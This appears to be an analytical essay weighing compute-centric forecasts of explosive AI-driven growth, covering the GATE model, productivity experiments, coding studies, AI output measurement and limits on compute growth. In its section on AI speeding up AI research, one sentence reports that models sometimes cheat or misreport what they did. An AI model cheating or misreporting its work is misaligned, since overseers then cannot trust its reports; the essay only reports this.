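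In GATE, tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so weak links hold back output less than at the 0.5 used by Korinek and colleagues or the 0.3 used by Jones and Tonetti. Whether workers can change tasks matters just as much. If the supply of digital workers becomes unlimited for a share *f* of tasks and people keep doing their current tasks, the gain in *N* follows Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula. If people can move freely to the remaining tasks, as in GATE's default settings, that gain is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*).

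| Share of tasks with unlimited digital workers | Effective labour, workers move (elasticity 0.61) | Workers stay put (0.61) | Workers move (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times | 27 times |

These are upper limits, relative to an economy in which people do every task. They help explain how growth can take off well before full automation. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI could take over another 15 percent of tasks each year. Going from 30 to 45 percent of tasks automated in one year could raise effective labour by up to 84 percent, and output by up to 49 percent if other capital stayed the same. Spread over thirty years, the same output gain would add only a little over 1 percent a year.

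In GATE, a single planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, computing hardware, other capital, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training and running AI. The model has no companies, banks or governments. The planner maximizes the value people get from consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. By default, the planner knows in advance exactly how much automation each increase in compute will bring.

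After full automation, AI can replace people at any task, so the economy can expand its labour force by building more computers. Growth then levels off at a high rate, because some output is spent on more machines and total output rises in line with them.

### GATE's growth rates

Cunningham's table of forecasts lists growth of 30 percent a year by 2035 for GATE, but on the model's default path, world output already grows by 23 percent in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both helped build the model, call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to be correct.

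In Potlogea and Ho's default simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. Reaching 30 percent growth, their threshold for "explosive" growth, requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The tasks that still need people held growth back less than Potlogea and Ho had expected.

They then add three obstacles:

- developers count only a tenth of the benefits of research when deciding how much to invest
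- investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks
- workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work

With all three in place, the world economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies at their peak. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

Economists and podcast hosts Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried other settings of the model for *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). When they reduced the 55 percent gap to 40 percent, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. A narrower gap delays the surge because the upper threshold stays fixed, so automation needs about 40 times as much compute to begin. Even with the most pessimistic settings they could enter, growth reached 10 percent in 2030. Benzell objects that a model of AI takeoff should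 allow for the possibility that no takeoff happens.

Epoch AI says GATE's results depend on the chosen inputs and are not its own forecasts. It recommends using the model to study broad patterns. The software can also fail to find the planner's best path, so Epoch AI advises changing the inputs slightly when a result looks strange.

### The $25 trillion investment

GATE's planner invests far more in AI than companies do. According to Potlogea and Ho, the best policy in the model would have been to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24 percent of world output. That is about 125 times the roughly $200 billion that Epoch AI estimates major AI companies spent in 2024. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate commitment is 2 percent of the planner's figure.

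The planner invests so much because full automation would be extremely valuable. If AI could do all the work for which people now earn $50 trillion a year, reaching full automation even one year sooner could justify trillions in spending. The planner accepts steep price increases for rushed chip production, so a large share of the money would pay for speed rather than additional chips.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend less than GATE's planner. Developers capture only part of the benefits, governments may restrict AI or tax its profits, and investors may be cautious or copy one another. But when the planner ignores nine-tenths of the benefits of research, investment in 2025 barely changes. Adding uncertainty about automation lowers investment to about 15 percent of world output, which is still more than $16 trillion. They can't identify the main cause of the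 remaining difference. They take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

The second explanation deserves at least as much weight. Investors have money at stake, and a model that misses their spending by a factor of more than 80, even with its two investment frictions switched on, may also be wrong about the returns. The gap also undermines the dates in the default simulation, because growth of 23 percent in 2027 depends on spending that the planner would have started in 2025. The results for a given share of automated tasks depend less on these dates, but they still require someone to pay for enough digital workers to use AI's new abilities.

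### Criticism from economists

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, recommended publishing the paper. He praised its treatment of physical limits and its distinction between better software, which improves every chip, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. To his knowledge, nobody had built that distinction into a macroeconomic model before, and he considers it essential for understanding investment.

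His most serious concern is that GATE fixes the elasticity between tasks. An AI system that handles routine work today may make experienced staff more valuable, while a later one may supervise or replace them. The relationship between people and AI would then change during the decades GATE covers, and he thinks this could significantly alter the model's predictions.

Golub also questions the assumption that more training makes AI cheaper to run, since developers generally charge the most per word for their largest models. Larger models might solve a problem in fewer steps, but he wants Epoch AI to quantify this. He also objects to the idea of accumulating digital workers, arguing that companies accumulate chips and algorithms, and switch copies of a model on and off as needed.

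Benzell and Fradkin focus on the curve that links compute to automation in GATE. Fradkin calls its shape "kind of made up", and Benzell sees no particular justification for it. They also object that GATE uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, even ones as different as driving a bus and trimming a hedge. Fradkin concedes that macroeconomists routinely make such assumptions, but he thinks the choice matters more here. Benzell recommends a lower elasticity to reflect the few tasks that act as weak links.

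GATE also treats all physical capital as alike. Full automation would require robots for farms, mines and building sites, and Fradkin points out that the world hasn't yet finished replacing petrol cars with electric ones. Benzell considers what 20 percent growth in 2027 would require even if AI could suddenly do every desk job. He assumes that AI could take over about a quarter of work without new physical equipment, and concludes that it would have to take over practically all of that quarter at once. Both economists put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand before studying GATE, and they barely changed their estimates afterwards.

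The planner also never wastes compute on duplication, whereas competing developers train similar models. Benzell proposes correcting for this by dividing training compute by five, the number of leading developers. If compute grows tenfold a year, that would delay automation by only about eight months. He considers the planner's saving decisions a larger flaw. As machines replace workers, income shifts from wage earners to owners of capital, who may save a very different share of it. A year before the discussion, he had advised Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate.

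Golub similarly suggests adding taxes and subsidies to see how policy changes the path of investment. He doubts that private companies necessarily do too little AI research, because they also ignore some of its dangers to other people, such as the loss of control over weapons.

Potlogea and Ho reply that GATE is criticized from both sides. Economists point to slow adoption, a lack of robots and companies with market power. Some AI researchers consider the model too conservative because it leaves out AI's contribution to general productivity and the possibility that AI improves its own software very rapidly without more chips. Potlogea and Ho also argue that repeatedly adding constraints on growth can become a way of forcing a model to give the expected answer. They conclude that people who put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent are probably overconfident.

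Epoch AI's strongest evidence is that growth in GATE stays high when frictions are added, but the three frictions it tested concern investment and jobs. None of them slows firms' adoption of AI, makes robots harder to build, or changes the relationship between compute and automation. Even when investors in the model fear that automation will stop at 30 percent, more compute still leads to 100 percent. Epoch AI designed the option this way to study the transition to AI that can do everything. The simulations therefore show how an economy might behave on the way to full automation, including when investors doubt it will happen, but not how likely more compute is to achieve it.

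## Does more compute yield more economic output?

Compute-centric modellers assume a link between compute and output. One way to test it is to give people AI models trained with different amounts of compute and measure how quickly and how well the people work. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two such experiments.

### Translators with thirteen models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr to translate short business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali randomly gave each translator one of 13 language models or no AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale, and participants earned a bonus for grades of 6 or higher.

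Access to any AI model cut translators' average time per text from ten minutes to just under seven. Among translators with AI, a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3 percent and raised grades by a quarter of a point. Earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, rose by 16.1 percent. The same increase in compute saved slower translators 21.1 percent of their time, compared with 4.9 percent for faster ones.

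The models' compute spanned just over two orders of magnitude. Merali did not adjust for their release dates, so some of the effect may come from the better algorithms and data behind newer models.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) studied more varied work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took 26 minutes on average, such as correcting a report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece. They again worked with one of 13 models or without AI. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experts graded it 5 or higher out of 7.

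For each year of progress in the models, people finished about 8 percent faster. A tenfold increase in training compute saved about 6 percent of their time, half as much as in translation. This second estimate is very imprecise. If compute had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about three times in ten. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from 16 percent less time to 6 percent more.

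Merali uses the two estimates to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms. Training compute grew about sixfold a year across these models, which would account for 4.8 percentage points of an 8.3 percent annual improvement. Merali credits the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms, and gives the split as 56 to 44 percent in one part of the paper and 58 to 42 in another. Since the effect of compute could be zero or twice the estimate, the data fit almost any split.

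The 8 percent trend partly measures the benefit of having AI at all, because Merali counts people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. These people make up about a third of the participants in that calculation. The compute estimate uses only people with AI, so subtracting one from the other mixes two different comparisons.

The results for quality are clearer. Merali had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and a tenfold increase in compute raised their average grade by 0.51 points. The best models scored above 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 regardless of which model they used. They improved the drafts of weak models but made the work of the strongest ones worse.

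More compute therefore made the models better at these tasks, but the people using them did not produce better work. Firms might get the full benefit only by letting AI work alone. Compute-centric modellers also assume that AI works alone when they speak of automated tasks. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since translators' grades did rise with compute.

Merali also compared analytical tasks with "agentic" ones, which involve several steps in other software, such as making slides or a project timetable. Each year of model progress cut the time for analytical tasks by 10.7 percent and for agentic tasks by 4.8 percent, though the agentic estimate was too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. Participants had only a text chatbot that could not operate other software, so the result is a poor guide to the AI agents that firms can now buy.

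### From 26-minute tasks to the US economy

In both papers, Merali puts the results into Acemoglu's formula. The translation study leads to a ten-year productivity gain of 6.9 percent for the United States, on the assumption that developers will train models with 10<sup>30</sup> operations by 2030. That is about 100,000 times the compute of the largest models in the experiment. The later study leads to a gain of 20 percent:

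0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199.

The first number is the exposed share of tasks, the middle one is the productivity gain from AI, and the last is labour's share of costs. To calculate the productivity gain, Merali starts from an 81.3 percent rise in earnings per minute with AI, then reduces the time per task by 8 percent a year for five years to represent the middle of the decade. This makes workers 175 percent more productive than they would be without AI.

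The formula requires the share of labour costs that firms save, not the 175 percent increase in productivity. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36 percent of the time to do the same work, so the saving is 64 percent. Using this figure reduces the ten-year gain from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

The starting value is also doubtful. The 81.3 percent figure is the gain relative to a statistically adjusted baseline of $0.69 a minute. In the raw data, people without AI earned $0.98 a minute and people with AI earned $1.47, a difference of 50 percent. Average time per task fell by only 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Earnings per minute rose much more because a few very fast finishers pulled up that average.

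Merali also drops Acemoglu's assumption that firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of exposed tasks. Merali's reason is that language models cost so little to run. AI help for all the translators together cost less than a dollar. The objection is reasonable, since the 23 percent figure comes from computer vision, but dropping the assumption multiplies the result by more than four and has nothing to do with the experiments. In the 2024 paper, this change explains more of the difference from Acemoglu's forecast than better AI does.

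| Version of the 2025 calculation | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| With the cost saving in place of the productivity gain | 7.2% |
| Also starting from 50 percent instead of 81.3 percent | 6.4% |
| Also restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent | 1.5% |

Even the lowest figure is more than twice Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. The experiments therefore give economists some reason to let savings per task grow, although not at a rate that would produce explosive growth. They can't show how quickly AI will become able to do new kinds of work, because Merali chose all the tasks in advance. They also leave out projects that last for days and involve many people.

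### GPT-4.5

A more capable model can also be too expensive to be worth using. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model. Software developers paid $75 per million tokens they sent to it and $150 per million it produced. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 solved 37 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, up from 9 percent for GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason, solved 87 percent.

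OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers less than five months after releasing it. It recommended GPT-4.1 instead, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and which OpenAI considered similar or better at many important tasks. Nobody appears to have measured what people produced with GPT-4.5, so the case is evidence about cost, not productivity. Still, a modeller who looked only at training compute would have overestimated GPT-4.5's commercial value.

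### Writing code and releasing software

Software is a good test of whether faster work leads to more output, because developers leave a record of each stage. They save related changes to their code as a "commit", ask colleagues to check and accept them through a "pull request", and publish finished versions as releases.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers one year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

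The gain shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and publishing software:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI agents tend to write more lines of code for the same job, which partly explains the first row but not the fall from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute that fall to people still having to review the code, combine it and decide when to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, slightly lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They caution that their model of software production is highly simplified.

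The 30 percent figure covers only developers who had published releases shortly before they adopted AI. It also excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves. If companies let agents handle later stages, more of the extra code could reach users.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people use more software. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But total use of new apps did not rise, judging by ratings or downloads in their first three months. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them. The data cannot separate these explanations, and the data exclude software that companies build for their own use.

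### The company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of this increase came from changes that affected the whole company. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and also compared it with colleagues' output in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. The average gain over all the months in which developers used AI is between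 14 and 42 percent, depending on the statistical method. They regard the company as a favourable case and their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. At that rate, every tenfold increase in spending goes with about 50 percent more pull requests. This suggests steeply diminishing returns, but other things changed too, so it is not an estimate of what an extra dollar buys.

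Most of the difficulty came at the review stage. Pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. Reviewers also left written comments less often. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so quality had not visibly collapsed, although many defects never lead to a change being undone.

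He and his colleagues looked for signs that developers were gaming the target. Pull requests became larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so they weren't simply the same work split into smaller pieces. But none of these checks measures what the extra code is worth to the company or its customers.

The two coding studies differ on why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues saw the effect jump among the earliest users of Claude Code when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. The effect did not grow among early users of a code-completion tool whose underlying model stayed the same. They conclude that better models drive the increase. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose as developers gained experience with AI, but the researchers could not isolate the effect of new models. A made-up release date that they tested, in August 2025, appeared to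 raise output as much as the real ones did.

The cause of the growing gains matters for compute-centric forecasts. If better models cause them, more compute should raise output fairly directly. If practice causes them, part of the gain would have come without any new model, and that part will fade once developers know their tools. Code completion leaves developers little to learn, so the comparison by Demirer and colleagues does not rule out practice as a cause.

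### How much AI does the United States produce?

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) covers the whole country instead of individual workers. Official statistics scatter AI across industries such as cloud computing and software publishing, so the paper uses electricity consumption data to estimate how many hours AI chips ran, then multiplies those hours by the chips' rental price. It estimates that US spending on AI compute rose 142 percent, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025.

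They then adjust for quality. The price per token of a given level of benchmark performance fell by about 97 percent a year, but answers became 2.2 times as long each year. The price of a comparable answer therefore fell by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought 16 times as many comparable answers as it had a year earlier. For training, they assume that better algorithms triple the value of each operation every year. With these adjustments, US AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

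The adjustment measures how much more of an existing service a dollar buys, which can differ greatly from how much more the service is worth. A company with only 100 contracts to check gains little if AI can check 1,600 for the same price. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They rely on that link to calculate AI output, so their growth rates can't be evidence for it.

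They also estimate an "AI GDP" by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island, which imports electricity and labour and sells AI services to everyone else. In 2025, the island would have produced about $250 billion, a little under 1 percent of US GDP. This figure is rough because they assume that developers use half of their compute for training and half for running models, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the compute behind them.

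### The arithmetic of a small sector

A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Suppose AI makes up 1 percent of an economy, the rest grows by 2 percent a year, and prices don't change.

| Year | GDP growth if AI grows 30% a year | GDP growth if AI doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 8.9% |
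| 5 | 2.7% | 14.7% |

If the AI sector grew 30 percent a year, which would be exceptional for an industry, it would add only 0.3 points to GDP growth in the first year and 0.7 in the fifth. If it doubled every year, it would make up 23 percent of the economy after five years and account for most of GDP growth. Very fast growth could therefore follow a weak first year or two, but this is not necessarily likely, because the sector can keep doubling only if customers are willing to spend an ever larger share of their income on AI.

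Falling prices limit how much a rise in AI output adds to measured GDP growth. Suppose AI output rises 20-fold in a year, its price falls by 95 percent, and nothing else in the economy changes. Customers still spend 1 percent of GDP on AI. The economy has grown by 19 percent measured at last year's prices, but by only 1 percent at this year's. US statisticians use a geometric average of the two, which here gives 9.6 percent.

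Even that figure would apply only if AI were a final product. Businesses buy much of it to make other things, and GDP counts the value of the final products. If a law firm uses 20 times as much AI and serves the same clients equally well for the same fees, GDP does not change. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all the quality improvements had reached final products.

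Like Jones, they point out that computing stayed a small share of GDP because its prices fell so quickly. They think AI could eventually differ because it may replace human labour instead of depending on it. Its price would then compete with wages, and more AI could raise output almost directly. The coding studies suggest that software development, one of the fields where AI is most advanced, has not reached that point.

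### Revenue and adoption

Sales are a rough guide to what customers think AI is worth. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, quoted by Sherwood News in 2026. Revenue more than tripled while the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at its usual pace. In August 2026, Reuters reported annualised revenue above $65 billion for Anthropic, and in September Axios reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and none of these figures is audited.

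This shows strong demand, but it does not establish the value of an index point. Sales also grew because more people heard of the products and developers had more chips to serve them. And an AI company's revenue is a cost to its customers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's products per developer grew 20-fold, while output per developer grew by 70 percent.

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

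The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. In a McKinsey survey from the same month, 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent, despite a year of rapid progress in AI. These are companies' own assessments, and profits may not reflect benefits that competition passes on to customers as lower prices.

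## Can compute and capability keep growing at recent rates?

Raw compute has grown about fourfold a year because developers have spent more and hardware has become cheaper. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, since it would eventually absorb all income. That limit doesn't apply to cheaper hardware or better algorithms, although they have limits of their own. If spending slows, how much capability growth continues will depend on whether developers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, and on how much of that research AI can do itself.

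### How long can spending outgrow GDP?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about 2.3 percent of US GDP, assuming GDP of $32 trillion. The table shows how soon their spending would reach 5 and 10 percent of GDP at three rates of spending growth, if GDP grows by 5 percent a year including inflation.

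| Yearly growth in spending | Years until 5% of GDP | Years until 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| 77% (planned for 2026) | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 150% (the DeepMind team's average for the past decade) | 0.9 | 1.7 |

At 77 percent a year, the four companies would pass 5 percent of GDP in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029.

The starting figure is rough. It includes these companies' spending outside the United States and some spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and it leaves out other AI developers' spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. But halving the starting figure postpones each date by only 16 months if spending grows 77 percent a year.

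The ceiling is uncertain too, because investors could decide to spend well over 10 percent of US GDP. GATE's planner would have spent 24 percent of world output, and 10 percent of US GDP is only about 3 percent of world output. But doubling the ceiling would add only 16 months before spending reached it. Faster economic growth wouldn't add much time either. If GDP grew by 18 percent a year including inflation, roughly the rate that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches in 2030, spending would reach 10 percent of GDP after 3.7 years instead of 2.8.

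Spending growth may slow before spending reaches any limit. Carpinelli and colleagues report that purchases of computers and related equipment in the US national accounts grew at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. The United States imports much of this hardware, so the investment adds less to US GDP than the amount spent.

Once spending grows only as fast as GDP, extra spending raises compute by 5 percent a year and better hardware multiplies it by 1.5, for total growth of 1.58-fold a year. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year instead of 11-fold. At 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index would then gain about 10 points a year instead of 16, nearly two-thirds of its former rate. The gain would be smaller if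 algorithms improved more slowly than before.

### Power, chips, data and construction

The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If one training run used all of that capacity, training compute per run kept growing fivefold a year, and the electricity needed per operation fell 30 percent a year, a run would need about 41 gigawatts three years later. The whole United States uses roughly 480 gigawatts on average. Developers could reduce the peak by spreading a run over several sites or training for longer. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that runs already take three months or more, and cite a 2025 forecast that they will stop getting longer by around 2027.

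Local opposition also limits building. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports in *The Economist* that protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have dropped $85 billion of projects in three years. That $85 billion is only about an eighth of what the four largest spenders planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Few companies can make advanced chips. A factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and Carpinelli and colleagues stress that the expertise needed to run one profitably is hard to copy. Each AI chip also needs expensive built-in memory from another small group of manufacturers, so a memory shortage can delay finished chips. Despite these constraints, the industry has so far expanded the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold a year.

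Training runs have grown faster than that. OpenAI's final training runs used about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024. If those runs grow fivefold a year while the company's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, they would need all of its research compute by about 2030, leaving none for experiments.

Factories and data centres also take years to build, so investors have to commit money long before they see returns on earlier projects. With a two-year delay and spending growth of 77 percent a year, they must commit to spending three times as much as today before today's projects have earned anything. Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, which predicts that compute growth will slow as these delays lengthen.

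A shortage of data may limit some AI abilities more than others. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have got around this in mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and costly experiment. Average test scores could therefore keep rising while AI improves slowly at much of the work people are paid for.

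### What a compute slowdown does to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in November 2025 to estimate how much slower compute growth would delay longer time horizons. They start from OpenAI's record up to 2025, when the METR time horizon and total research compute both grew at steady rates. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

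Improvements also get harder to find. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments, the yearly increase in *A* is proportional to

*A*<sup>1 − β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>.

Here λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. That rate stays constant only if *E*<sup>λ</sup> and *A*<sup>β</sup> grow equally fast, so *A* must grow λ/β times as fast as *E*. When compute growth changes, algorithmic progress adjusts, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of the adjustment happens within months.

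If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, the result is

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent. Growth is on a logarithmic scale, so going from fourfold to twofold a year halves it. As long as ε and λ/β are constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon.

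Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, fourfold annual growth in compute doubles the horizon every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

They also used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models behind their estimate to test whether ε is constant. A single value of ε explains 91 percent of the variation in time horizons after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, and 95 percent after a further adjustment for how well developers balanced model size against data. The largest models had slightly shorter time horizons than a constant ε predicts, which may mean that returns to compute diminish.

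Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported by *The Information* in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80 percent reliability on them would take seven years longer than the trend suggests. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. When the model allows for diminishing returns, a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

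These dates look too late for the shorter milestones. A working month is about 167 hours, at most 3.4 doublings away from METR's later result for Claude Mythos Preview. Those doublings would take two years if the horizon doubles every seven months and just over one year if it doubles every four. At either rate, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability before or around the start of the projected slowdown, so the slowdown could hardly delay that milestone. It could still delay AI's progress to tasks that take people a year.

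### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only input to algorithmic research. The table compares their model with one in which algorithmic efficiency triples every year regardless of compute, using their estimate of ε for both.

| Growth of compute | Horizon doubles every (algorithms depend on compute) | Horizon doubles every (algorithms triple yearly regardless) |
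|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2-fold a year | 14 months | 10 months |
| 1.58-fold a year (spending grows with GDP) | 21 months | 12 months |
| None | Never | 17 months |

The two models agree while compute grows fourfold a year, as in the past, but differ widely once spending stops outgrowing GDP.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that new algorithms help mainly at larger scale. If so, even the second model is too optimistic. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a smaller scale.

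The assumption about compute also rules out a large speed-up from AI that does research. If algorithmic progress depends only on experiments, adding a million AI researchers would make no difference without more chips. But if it also depends on researchers' labour, AI that does their work could keep algorithms improving through a compute slowdown, or even make them improve faster.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

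AI already writes most of the code at some AI companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The latter figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

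The amount of code written is a poor measure of research, as the gap between lines of code and software releases on GitHub suggests. Anthropic tested judgement instead, by comparing AI with its researchers at making decisions in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researcher 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But models still fail some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and they sometimes cheat or misreport what they did.

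Most estimates of the overall speed-up rely on self-reports. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff reported about a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate.

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, identifies three factors that determine AI's effect on research as a whole: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Under Charles Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, if AI became infinitely productive at 80 percent of research tasks, weighted by cost, research would speed up fivefold with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, but only twofold with an elasticity of 0.3.

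### The research loop

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find still better algorithms. Every technology that helps its own makers has some feedback of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if developers add no more people or chips.

They multiply three quantities:

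return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms.

Progress accelerates if the return to research, multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency, exceeds 1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gain must also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or progress slows because new ideas get harder to find. Each index point must therefore add about 15 percent to research effort.

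They estimate that productivity actually rises by about 9 percent per point, based on a fourfold rise over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. At 9 percent per point, a 2.7-fold gain in algorithms would raise research effort only 1.8-fold, and the acceleration would fade.

Even 9 percent per point is probably too high. The same calculation with METR's survey gives 2 to 4 percent. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries were only about a third of model development costs. If labour's contribution to research matches that share, making staff four times as productive multiplies total research effort by about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

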